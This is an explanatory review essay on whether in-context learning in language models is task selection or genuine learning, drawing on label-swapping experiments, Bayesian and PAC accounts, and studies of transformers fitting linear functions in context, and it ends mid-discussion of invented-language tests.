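# When does in-context adaptation count as learning rather than retrieval?

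## What in-context learning is and what is in dispute

In-context learning is a language model's adaptation to a task from material in its prompt, the text a user gives it, while the model itself stays unchanged. For example, a user who wants to sort film reviews by sentiment can write out a few reviews, label each "positive" or "negative", add one more review with no label, and have the model continue the text. Capable models usually add the correct label. Since 2020 researchers have disagreed about how to describe this. Some say the model learns from the examples how to sort reviews. Others say it could already sort them, and the examples only show which of its many abilities the user wants.

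Changing the labels while keeping the reviews the same can distinguish between these accounts, because they then predict different answers. With ordinary labels, both predict the same answers.

| Review in the prompt | Ordinary labels | Swapped labels | Made-up labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A warm, very funny film." | positive | negative | bar |
| "Two hours of tedium." | negative | positive | foo |
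| "The best acting of the year." (the user gives no label) | answer that fits: positive | answer that fits: negative | answer that fits: bar |

In this literature, a task is a rule that assigns outputs to inputs. Sorting reviews into positive and negative is a stored task for any large model, which can do it without seeing any examples because reviews and verdicts on them are so common in its training text. When the examples in a prompt use ordinary labels, the model only has to recognize that the prompt concerns sentiment. Picking out a stored task in this way is task selection. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls it task recognition, and *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) calls it "task retrieval", though it doesn't involve fetching documents.

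With swapped labels, the stored task gives the wrong answer on every review, so the model has to use the way the examples pair reviews with labels. It also has to do this with made-up labels, since "foo" and "bar" carry no sentiment. A model that answers correctly there has learned a task, in the sense of acquiring an input-output mapping that was not stored. How much it has learned is less clear, because two examples only have to show which label goes with praise and which with criticism, and do not have to teach the model what praise sounds like.

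Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran all three versions on the models of that time, usually with 16 examples of each class in the prompt. They scored the swapped version against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score zero. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with ordinary labels to 22.5% with every label swapped. Small models' accuracy barely changed, which suggests that they ignored how the examples paired inputs with labels and applied the task they already had. With made-up labels, large models lost little accuracy and small ones lost a lot.

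Later work on small models has produced conflicting results. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, eight labelled film reviews. It scored 92.5% with true labels and 47.4% with swapped ones, so it followed the ordinary rule about as often as the reversed one. Krishna Kumar concludes that examples can refine what a small model already does with a label but cannot redefine the label. That is a strong conclusion to draw from eight examples, especially since the prompt also included an instruction to classify the review's sentiment, which contradicted the swapped examples. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model did adopt swapped labels on financial news, but it needed substantially more examples than it did to take on a persona. In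 *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model, including some with little more than a billion parameters, adopted swapped labels on tasks such as detecting hate speech.

### Pretraining, prompts and frozen weights

A language model gets its abilities in pretraining. It predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that made in-context learning famous, has 175 billion of them. Developers can later fine-tune a model by adjusting its weights further on examples of one particular task.

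In-context learning uses a prompt containing input-output examples, called demonstrations. The GPT-3 paper typically used between 10 and 100. The model processes them together with the new input in a forward pass, a single run of calculation from input to output. The demonstrations change the intermediate values in that calculation but not the model's weights, which researchers describe as frozen. The adaptation therefore does not persist once the prompt is removed.

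The standard definition comes from the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). It describes an outer loop, in which pretraining builds a broad set of skills, and an inner loop, in which the model uses those skills on a particular sequence of text to "rapidly adapt to or recognize the desired task". Brown and colleagues call the inner loop in-context learning, and *When Context Sticks* (2026) still explains it in these terms. *The Prompt Report* (2024) notes that the original usage is somewhat loose. In one place Brown and colleagues allow the prompt to contain just an instruction, and in another they seem to reserve the term for prompts with demonstrations, which are what the dispute is mostly about.

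The phrase "adapt to or recognize" covers both accounts of the film reviews. Brown and colleagues state in a footnote that their terms are meant to be neutral on whether the model learns new tasks from scratch or recognises patterns from training. They list the same uncertainty among the limitations of their work and treat the possibilities as a spectrum. At one end, the demonstrations look exactly like material in the training data. Further along, the model recognises a familiar task in an unfamiliar format. At the other end, it acquires an entirely new skill. They expected the position on this spectrum to vary by task. Unscrambling words or using an invented word seemed likely to be new learning, while translation had to come from pretraining, since a few sentence pairs are not enough to learn a language from. They add that it is also unclear what humans learn from scratch.

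### Candidate tasks and Bayes' rule

A few demonstrations rarely fit only one task. Two labelled reviews are compatible with sorting by sentiment, and also with sorting by length or by whether the review contains a comma. Bayes' rule gives a precise way to weigh such candidates. Each one starts with a prior, its probability before the demonstrations come in. To update, multiply each candidate's prior by the probability that this task would have produced these demonstrations, then rescale so that the results add up to one. The result is the posterior:

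$$p(\tau \mid D) = \frac{p(\tau)\,p(D \mid \tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} p(\tau')\,p(D \mid \tau')}$$

Here τ is a candidate task, D is the set of demonstrations, and the sum runs over all candidates. For a new input, a Bayesian predictor averages the candidates' answers, weighted by their posteriors. Li, Hou and colleagues (2024) write a language model's prediction in this form in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* and consider the model to have identified the task once one candidate dominates the average.

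For the swapped reviews, suppose for illustration that the ordinary sentiment task has a prior of 0.999 and the swapped task 0.001, and that each task gives probability 0.9 to a label that fits it and 0.1 to one that does not. Each demonstration with a swapped label then multiplies the odds in favour of the swapped task by nine. The posterior of the swapped task is about 0.42 after three such demonstrations and about 0.87 after four, so the strong prior delays the switch but does not prevent it.

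Demonstrations cannot raise the probability of a task whose prior is zero, because Bayesian updating multiplies the prior. The tasks with a prior above zero are called the support of the prior, and much of the dispute is about which tasks those are. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gave the selection account its Bayesian form, in which the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share. The model already had to infer concepts of this kind in pretraining to continue documents coherently. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) describes the prompt as reweighting a prior over tasks, and its proofs assume that every task has a prior above some fixed positive number.

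Whether Bayesian updating amounts to selection depends on what the prior covers. If the prior covers only a short list of stored tasks, updating means picking from the list. If it covers an entire family, such as every straight-line relation between two quantities, the same arithmetic estimates a slope and an intercept that may never have occurred in training, and most statisticians would call that learning. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) accordingly treats the Bayesian view and the view that models acquire a learning algorithm as complementary. Researchers who show that a model behaves like a Bayesian predictor still have to find out what its prior covers to tell whether it is selecting or learning.

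### The textbook definition of learning

Valiant (1984) gave computer science a formal definition of learning in *A Theory of the Learnable*. He described learning as "knowledge acquisition in the absence of explicit programming" and asked which classes of rules a machine can acquire in a reasonable number of steps. This work led to the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework.

The textbook definition of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning starts with a class of possible rules, a tolerated error ε and a tolerated chance of failure δ. The learner receives examples whose inputs are drawn independently from one distribution and labeled by an unknown rule in the class. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, it must produce a rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same distribution. A class is learnable if some learner can do this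 for every rule in the class and every distribution of inputs, given enough examples, where the number needed depends on ε and δ. For example, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a learner that classifies film reviews must have at least a 95% chance of producing a rule that misclassifies no more than 10% of new reviews.

The PAC definition places no condition on the mechanism and does not require any weight to change, so a program can satisfy it just by selecting a rule it already has. Suppose the class contains only two rules, ordinary sentiment and swapped sentiment, and the program has both stored. One correctly labelled review is enough to identify which rule is in force, and from then on the program makes no errors. Wies and colleagues adapted the definition to a frozen language model, requiring its error to come within ε of the lowest achievable error with probability at least 1 − δ. They proved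 that in-context learning meets this definition efficiently under their assumptions, but still concluded that in their setting it is "more about identifying the task than about learning it".

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, also argues that in-context learning fits the mathematical definition, in a version that, as TechTalks (2025) describes it, asks for good performance on a different distribution from that of the examples. Sewon Min, whose experiments with random labels did much to popularise the selection view, draws the line elsewhere. In an exchange published in The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, she reserves "learning" for gaining an intrinsic ability that the model did not have before, and holds that this takes gradient updates, the weight adjustments of training. By that standard in-context learning is never learning, whatever the model does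 with foo and bar. The standard is consistent, but it answers the question before any experiment, and it would put a model that could pick up any rule whatever from its prompt in the same class as one that could only choose between two.

### Four positions and four criteria

Li and colleagues set out three of the four main positions. The first, task selection, is that demonstrations only identify a stored task. The second, the learning-algorithm view, which they call meta-learning, is that pretraining gives the model a general procedure, such as regression or gradient descent, which it runs on the demonstrations. The third, structured task selection, is that the model selects a combination of stored tasks, which can be new even though its parts are not. For example, it might sort reviews by sentiment and then rename "positive" as "bar". The fourth main position is that the question is ill-formed,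 because a model trained on nearly everything never encounters anything wholly new. The Gradient's article ends close to this view.

None of these is generally accepted. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (July 2026) still describes the mechanisms as not fully understood. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that experiments on in-context learning often lead to contradictory conclusions because they are sensitive to settings.

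The answer affects how far anyone can trust a model on a task unlike anything in its training data. If demonstrations only select among stored tasks, a model given examples of a truly unfamiliar task will apply the nearest stored one, perhaps fluently, and more examples will not correct the error. De Wynter's tests give some reason for caution, since they showed that in-context learning generalises to unseen tasks only to a limited extent, even though it meets the formal definition of learning.

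Researchers have proposed four criteria for telling the accounts apart. The most direct is success on new mappings, as with the made-up labels. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) describes this as the difference between learning a novel task and recovering one from training. However, it is hard to show that a mapping is new. Pan and colleagues used arbitrary numbers, letters and symbols as labels for this purpose, but acknowledged that a model might translate these back into concepts it already had, which they would count as an advanced form of recognition.

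Another criterion is dependence on pretraining. If a model succeeds only on tasks that were in its training data or closely resemble ones that were, selection looks more likely. But a learning algorithm would also have to come from pretraining, so some dependence is certain, and the useful question is what in pretraining the success depends on.

A third test is how accuracy changes as examples are added. In the invented numbers above, four demonstrations nearly settled the choice between two tasks, and more would have added little. A model that is estimating a rule should keep improving for much longer. According to the theoretical analysis in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), tests with few examples mainly measure whether the model identifies the right family of tasks, while tests with more examples also measure learning within that family.

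Finally, a system can be tested under distribution shift, where the test data or tasks differ from those it was prepared on. A model might see demonstrations that are all film reviews and then have to label a restaurant review, or it might have to follow a kind of rule that pretraining never covered. Failure on such a test is hard to interpret because the textbook definition of learning covers only inputs from the same distribution. A system can fail on the restaurant review and still have learned, in Valiant's sense, to label film reviews.

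## The case that examples only select a stored task

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, showed that GPT-3 sometimes did better with an instruction alone than with several examples, which would be surprising if the examples were teaching it the task. They suggested that examples in these cases help the model locate a task it has already learned. The selection view extends this explanation to in-context learning in general.

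### How next-word prediction could produce selection

Xie and colleagues explain why a model trained only to predict text should be able to select tasks. In their account, a hidden concept governs how each document develops. A short biography, for example, typically gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that has learned to infer the concept from such patterns can do the same with the examples in a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

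In the mathematical version, each concept θ is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unobserved states and emits a token from each. Generating a document means drawing a concept from a prior p(θ) and then running it. Xie and colleagues assume that pretraining fits this distribution exactly. A prompt Sₙ contains n examples that all come from one concept θ*, with a delimiter such as a line break between them. For a finite set of concepts, the model's prediction of the output y for a new input x is then

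$$p(y\mid S_n,x)\;\propto\;\sum_{\theta} p(y\mid S_n,x,\theta)\;e^{\,n\,r_n(\theta)}\;p(\theta),\qquad r_n(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(S_n,x\mid\theta)}{p(S_n,x\mid\theta^*)}$$

The quantity rₙ(θ) measures, per example, how much worse concept θ explains the prompt than the true concept θ* does. It is zero for θ*, so the weight of θ* does not shrink. If a rival's rₙ settles at −1, its weight shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 with each example and is below 1% of its starting value after five. As the number of examples n grows, every rival's weight approaches zero and only θ* affects the answer.

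This would be ordinary Bayesian updating if prompts looked like pretraining text, but they don't. In a biography, "German" leads on to an occupation and hardly ever to "Mahatma Gandhi", so every join between examples is improbable and adds noise. Xie and colleagues prove that selection still succeeds if, for every rival concept, the signal inside an example outweighs the noise at its edges:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)\;>\;\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

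Here k is the number of tokens in an example, KLⱼ measures how far the two concepts differ in predicting the j-th token, and the two ε terms bound the errors from the start of each example and from the delimiter. Under this condition, the model's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of examples goes to infinity. Longer examples help because they add signal without adding boundaries between examples. Every token adds signal, including those in the inputs, so a model could identify a task partly from the kind of text in the prompt, whatever the labels are.

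Xie and colleagues then trained small models on about ten million tokens of synthetic text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Adding examples made no difference when all the pretraining text came from a single concept, so the models needed training text with several concepts to tell apart. In-context learning also failed when the pretraining text moved between tokens at random, even though the model had seen every possible transition. These results show that next-token training can be enough to produce selection, although text from hidden Markov models is a crude stand-in for real text.

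### What random labels do to accuracy

If demonstrations only identify the task, wrong labels should do little harm as long as the rest of the prompt makes the task recognisable. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* on six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. They ran each model in two ways, predicting either the label from the text or the text from each possible label, and counted these as 12 models. The tests covered 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, though the two largest models ran on only six of them. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, with either the correct labels or labels drawn at random from the possible answers.

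Random labels in the demonstrations lowered performance by 2.6 points on average in classification and by 1.7 points in multiple choice. In a test with two smaller models, labels that were always wrong preserved at least 92% of the benefit of demonstrations in three of four comparisons. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification in the fourth comparison but still did better than with no demonstrations.

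Other changes to the prompt lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated collection lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted labels directly. Demonstrations that no longer paired inputs with labels worked about as well as no demonstrations, or worse. Min and colleagues conclude that if learning means capturing the correspondence between inputs and labels in the examples, their results suggest that language models do not learn new tasks at test time. They add that the models do learn in a broader sense, which includes adapting to the format and to the kinds of inputs and labels.

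The averages make the evidence look stronger than it is. Several models that predicted labels directly were not significantly better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much. The effect of random labels also varied by dataset, and GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news sentences. Min and colleagues acknowledge both points and cite later work in which systematically wrong labels substantially lowered classification performance.

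Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, asked what models gain from demonstrations if not the mapping. They gave four instruction-tuned models, including a version of ChatGPT, five demonstrations each on nine classification datasets and compared the answers with those the same models gave without demonstrations. Some answers fell outside the set of allowed labels, such as "neutral" when the only options were positive and negative. Others had an allowed meaning but a wording that the scoring script didn't recognise, such as "no-entailment" for "non-entailment". The rest were valid answers, right or wrong. The improvement from demonstrations therefore divides into three parts:

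- **Label space:** correct answers gained because the model stopped using labels outside the allowed set.
- **Label format:** correct answers gained because the model started wording its labels in a recognisable way.
- **Discrimination:** valid answers that changed from wrong to right, minus those that changed from right to wrong.

Only a gain in discrimination reflects a better ability to tell the classes apart. Demonstrations improved label space and format for every model and dataset, and these improvements made up a large part of the total gain. Discrimination contributed least, and on every dataset its contribution was negative for at least one model, because demonstrations turned many right answers wrong as well as many wrong answers right. Listing the allowed labels in the instruction worked about as well as demonstrations for three of the four models. Incorrect labels in the demonstrations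 sharply reduced discrimination, but the models kept to the label set and format as before. Long and colleagues offer this as the reason Min and colleagues saw so little effect.

Their results on choosing demonstrations fit the selection view less well. When they picked the training examples most similar to the test input, discrimination rose substantially, and the models tended to repeat those examples' labels. When they took similar examples only from the wrong classes, the models did worse than with random examples. A model that used demonstrations only to recognise a sentiment task would have no reason to follow the label of a particular review, so these models were using individual input-label pairs, even if only by copying.

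### Selection between two stored tasks

Under the selection view, models can come to follow swapped labels, and the change need not be gradual, as a calculation with two stored tasks shows. The tasks and priors are the same as in the earlier example, 0.999 for "sentiment" and 0.001 for "reversed sentiment", but each task now gives probability 0.95 to a label that fits it and 0.05 to the other. A demonstration with a swapped label is then 19 times as likely under "reversed sentiment" as under "sentiment".

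| Swapped demonstrations | Odds of "reversed" to "sentiment" | Posterior of "reversed" | Probability of the swapped label on a new review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 19 to 999 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 361 to 999 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 6,859 to 999 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 130,321 to 999 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

If the model always gives the likelier label, its accuracy on swapped labels is 0% after two demonstrations and 100% after three. It learns no new mapping in between, because it had both tasks stored before the prompt began. A steep rise in accuracy can therefore come from selection alone. Because each demonstration multiplies the odds, making the reversed task a thousand times less likely at the start delays the switch by only two or three demonstrations.

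Real models show the same S-shaped curve. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* fits a Bayesian model of the same form, prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, to the answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five sets of yes-or-no questions. On held-out data, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the language model's actual probabilities. However, the switch could take dozens of demonstrations, and later examples added less evidence than earlier ones. The researchers had also chosen behaviours that the language model could carry out but would rarely show unprompted. In Bayesian terms, these tasks have a low prior but are inside the support, so the fit provides no information about tasks outside it.

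The calculation also suggests another explanation for the small models' difficulty with swapped labels. In Krishna Kumar's experiments, one swapped example lowered scores on sentiment tasks by 5 to 10 points, and after eight, Llama was about equally likely to follow either rule. A selector that gave the reversed task a prior of 0.001 would reach even odds after eight examples if each were about 2.4 times as likely under that task as under the original. It would switch with a few more examples, so the result doesn't show that the reversed task had zero prior probability. Llama may instead have been confused, and testing with more than eight examples would help separate these possibilities.

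The random labels used by Min and colleagues are harder to fit into the two-task example. If eight of 16 labels fit ordinary sentiment and eight fit the reverse, the evidence cancels and the prior determines the task, as the selection view requires. But about 23% of the time, random draws would reverse ten or more of the 16 labels, and the selector in the table would switch tasks. It would also switch whenever all the labels were wrong, yet the models that Min and colleagues tested with such labels kept most of their gains. On the selection view, those models must have given reversed tasks an extremely small prior, or treated each label as much weaker evidence than in the table. The view therefore cannot assign every model the same prior and explain both these results and those of larger models that do switch.

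### Larger models and arbitrary labels

The main objection to the selection view is that larger models can follow arbitrary labels. Wei and colleagues found this with both swapped and made-up labels, and Li and colleagues used a similar test to reject the view outright. They reasoned that if a model could only choose among tasks from pretraining, it should do no better than guessing when every answer is replaced by an arbitrary word, but the models they tested did much better. A model might plausibly have stored reversed sentiment as a task, since irony and deliberately wrong answers occur in ordinary text, but it is much less plausible that it stored a separate task for every pair of words a user might choose as labels.

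Defenders of selection can reply that using whatever labels the examples use could itself be a stored task. Ordinary text contains many arbitrary codes that a reader has to work out from context, such as the symbols in a map legend, the abbreviations in a table or the variable names in a program. A model pretrained on enough of this text could give relabelling a substantial prior. Scale improves selection too, so it would be unsurprising if larger models were better at relabelling. In the synthetic experiments of Xie and colleagues, where every test concept was stored, accuracy with 64 examples rose from 60% for a transformer with four layers to 85% for one with sixteen.

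Changes in training also affect how well models follow unusual labels. Symbol tuning is fine-tuning on demonstrations whose usual labels have been replaced with arbitrary symbols. According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), it made models much better at following swapped labels, even though the tuning data contained none. Ordinary instruction tuning had the opposite effect in Wei and colleagues' experiments. With every label swapped, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models against the true labels fell to as low as 31%, so they were largely following the examples, while the instruction-tuned versions never fell below the accuracy of random guessing. The reply predicts these results if relabelling is an ability that models bring to the prompt. The same results would be expected if models bring a general learning algorithm, which training could strengthen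 or weaken in the same way.

The reply also stretches the meaning of "stored task". With two classes and two labels, a model could store both possible matchings. With fourteen of each, there are about 87 billion matchings, and no model stores them one by one. It would have to store a general procedure and learn from the demonstrations which label goes with which class. That is capturing the correspondence between inputs and labels, which Min and colleagues treated as learning in the strict sense. The selection view is then reduced to the claim that the classes themselves come from pretraining, which is plausible for sentiment and brings the view close to structured task selection.

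### What the selection view rules out

The selection view rules out success on a task the model has not stored, because the model can only divide probability among the tasks it has. Suppose a user labels reviews "positive" when they contain an even number of letters, and the model stores only sentiment and reversed sentiment. About half the labels will fit each stored task by chance. The posterior will swing between the two tasks as examples come in, and accuracy on new reviews will stay near 50% however long the prompt gets. If one stored task fits slightly better than the others, the outcome is arguably worse, because more examples make the model more certain of a wrong task.

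Xie and colleagues assume in their theory that the prompt's concept belongs to the family of concepts used in pretraining. When they gave a trained model prompts from five new random concepts, in-context learning failed. They suggest that a model might get around this limit by separating what a concept is about from how its text is arranged, and then handling a new combination of the two.

A task can also be inside the support but so improbable that a model rarely finds it. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2025) analyse how the shape of the prior affects this. A heavy-tailed prior leaves more probability on unusual tasks. In their theory, this makes selection more robust when the test task differs from those in pretraining, but models generalise worse when training data are limited. Their tasks are points in a continuous space, such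 as the coefficients of a linear regression, so selecting a task means estimating it, which is largely the same as learning it.

If examples only select a stored task, a model should not succeed on tasks outside the pretraining support. Testing this prediction requires knowing what the support contains. Xie and colleagues knew because they generated the pretraining text themselves. Nobody knows this for a large commercial model, so a defender of the selection view can respond to any surprising success by claiming afterwards that the task was in the support. To test the view, researchers have to control the pretraining data or construct tasks that are very unlikely to have appeared in it.

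## The case that the model runs a learning algorithm on the examples

On the learning-algorithm view, a model's weights store a general fitting procedure, which the model uses to infer a rule from the examples in the prompt. Ordinary statistical software works the same way. A least-squares program runs the same code on any set of input-output pairs, finding the line with the smallest total squared error and using it to predict new outputs. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) notes that least squares could count as an in-context learner for linear rules. Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, are unusual because they acquire the procedure through training instead of having a programmer write it.

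If the model runs a learning algorithm on the examples, it should succeed on rules that were absent from its training, as long as the algorithm can fit them. A model that only selects among rules learned in training would fail on these.

### Transformers trained on random linear functions

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) made this testable in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* by generating all of the training data themselves. They trained a transformer from scratch on linear functions, with no text. Each function multiplies each of 20 input numbers by its own coefficient and adds up the results. For every training prompt, they drew the 20 coefficients at random, computed the outputs for a series of random inputs, and had the transformer predict each output from its input and the earlier input-output pairs. The transformer had 9.5 million parameters and was trained on 32 million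 different functions.

They then tested it on new functions, scaling the error so that always answering zero gives an error of 1. Least squares has no error with 20 or more pairs, because 20 pairs are enough to determine the 20 coefficients exactly. The transformer's error was close to that of least squares with fewer than 20 pairs, 0.02 with 20, and 0.0006 with 40. Simpler methods, such as averaging the outputs of the most similar inputs, did far worse.

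Picking the closest function from training cannot explain this. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among 32 million functions would leave an error of about 0.2, over 300 times the transformer's error when given 40 pairs. The transformer did about as well when they trained it on only 10,000 functions, even though the best match among those would leave an error of about 0.5. Even if the transformer had stored the whole family of linear functions, that would not support the selection view, because selecting one of them amounts to estimating its 20 coefficients.

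The procedure also worked on some prompts unlike those in training. In one test, the demonstrations all came from one region of the input space and the new input usually came from another. The error with 40 pairs rose only to 0.004. But tripling the size of the inputs raised it to 0.58, so the transformer had not acquired a fully general least squares procedure.

Garg and colleagues repeated the experiment with harder families of functions. When only three of the 20 coefficients were nonzero, the transformer nearly matched Lasso, a standard method for such problems. On random decision trees with 100 demonstrations, its error was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-fitting program. XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when the researchers gave it only the signs of the inputs, which alone determine the trees' outputs.

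### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

These results show what the transformer can do but not how. One proposal is that it runs gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. Gradient descent starts from a guess, works out how to change it to reduce the error, and takes a small step in that direction.

Suppose a prompt contains the examples x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 4, and asks for y at x = 3. The rule to fit is y = wx, where w is the slope. Half the squared error, and its gradient, are

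$$L(w)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(w-2)^2+(2w-4)^2\right],\qquad L'(w)=(w-2)\cdot 1+(2w-4)\cdot 2$$

With a starting slope of 0, the gradient is −2 − 8 = −10. A step size of 0.1 moves the slope to 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, so the prediction at x = 3 is 3.0. The correct slope is 2, which gives 6, so one step goes halfway to the correct answer.

An attention layer can produce the same number. Attention is the part of a transformer that lets one position in the prompt use information from the others. Each demonstration supplies a key and a value, and the new input supplies a query. Linear attention, a simplified version, multiplies the query by each key to get a score, then adds up the values weighted by their scores. If the keys are the inputs 1 and 2, the values are the outputs 2 and 4, and the query is 3, the scores are 3 and 6. The weighted sum is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and scaling by 0.1 gives 3.0.

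The two results agree because both calculations add up the same products in a different order:

$$\Big(\eta\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\,x \;=\; \eta\sum_i (x\,x_i)\,y_i$$

Here η is the step size and x is the new input. On the left, gradient descent first adds up the products of inputs and outputs to get the slope, then multiplies the slope by x. On the right, attention multiplies x by each example's input first, so the slope of 1.0 never has to appear in the network.

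von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved the general version, with any number of inputs and outputs. They also showed how further layers take further steps. Each layer subtracts from every example's output the part that the rule fitted so far already explains, and the next layer works on what remains. After the first step in the example, the slope of 1.0 explains 1 of the first output and 2 of the second, which leaves 1 and 2 as the new values.

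| Layer | Values it works on | Amount it adds | Prediction at x = 3 | Equivalent slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.75 | 5.25 | 1.75 |

Standard attention applies softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. With the keys and values above, it would return a weighted average of 2 and 4, so it could not reach 6 without further scaling. The exact equivalence therefore holds only for linear attention.

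### Which algorithm trained transformers run

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) notes that transformers can implement many algorithms, but only with specific weights. To test whether training finds such weights, Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression problems, each with ten examples and ten input variables, and compared it with one step of gradient descent at the best step size. The two methods had identical errors. After a correction for scale, the trained weights also matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets gave the same error. The match between the weights is stronger evidence than similar predictions alone, because two different calculations can give similar answers.

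Plain gradient descent matched deeper networks less well. Networks with two and five layers did better than two and five steps of plain gradient descent, respectively. Their behaviour matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step, which von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, though the match was looser with standard attention. Von Oswald and colleagues describe their networks as mesa-optimizers, meaning trained networks that themselves run an optimisation, but they expect their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

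Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that a transformer can also carry out ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls the coefficients towards zero. They then trained standard transformers on regression problems with eight inputs and compared their predictions with those of textbook methods. Large models matched least squares closely. With fewer than eight examples, many rules fitted the data exactly, and the models' predictions matched the rule with the smallest coefficients, as least squares does. When the outputs contained random noise, the models matched ridge regression, with the strength of the pull towards zero that Bayes' rule gives for each noise level. The Bayesian view and the learning-algorithm view describe the same behaviour here, because the prior covers every linear function.

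The algorithm that best described the model also changed with the number of layers. A single step of gradient descent described one-layer models best, though not well. Ridge regression fitted models with two to four layers, and least squares fitted those with eight or more. Akyürek and colleagues also trained small auxiliary networks, called probes, to read intermediate results from a model's activations. The probes could recover the sum of the input-output products from about layer 7 and the fitted coefficients from about layer 12, the order in which a least-squares calculation would need them. Probes did much worse on a model trained with fixed coefficients, which had nothing to infer from the prompt. Akyürek and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and probes can only show that a quantity is present, not that the model uses it.

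Researchers dispute whether gradient descent is the right description. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a second-order method, which takes into account how quickly the gradient changes. In the example above, the gradient changes by 5 for each unit of slope. Newton's method, the best-known second-order method, divides the gradient of 10 by 5 and reaches the correct slope of 2 in one step. Both sides accept that transformers fit a line, but they disagree about how.

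### Altered images and invented languages

Linear regression is a narrow family of problems, so a transformer trained on it might have learned a procedure that works only for that family. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, tried to train a transformer to learn more generally. They made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. For each task, they scrambled the images with a random linear transformation and shuffled which label went with which digit. The transformer saw a sequence of labeled images and had to predict the next label. They then gave it tasks made from other image collections without changing its weights.

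The table gives accuracy on the hundredth image, after 99 labelled examples. The comparison method trains a network by ordinary gradient descent on the same examples. Each collection has ten classes, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Collection | Transformer | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 53.4% | 37.9% |
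| CIFAR10 (colour photographs) | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 14.6% | 10.2% |

The transformer could not have stored the categories of clothing, since it was trained only on digits. Yet it was as accurate on clothing as a transformer trained on clothing. Its results on photographs and house numbers are weak, though 99 examples are very few for those collections. A method with more structure built in by hand did better than the transformer on all five collections.

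Kirsch and colleagues define a learning algorithm as a function from examples and a new input to a prediction, where the predictions improve with more examples. A model could meet this definition by selecting among tasks it learned in training. In their experiments, transformers trained on few tasks memorised them and did not improve with more examples. Transformers trained on more tasks did improve, but only on the training tasks, which Kirsch and colleagues call task identification. Only transformers trained on thousands of tasks also improved on unseen tasks and unseen datasets. A rise in accuracy with more examples is therefore evidence of learning only if it occurs on new tasks.

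Using a language takes more than labeling inputs. In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers could pick up an invented language from a prompt. Each language came from a randomly generated automaton, a simple machine that moves between states and emits a symbol with each move. A prompt contained several strings from one automaton, and the model had to predict how further strings would continue. None of the test automata had been used in training.

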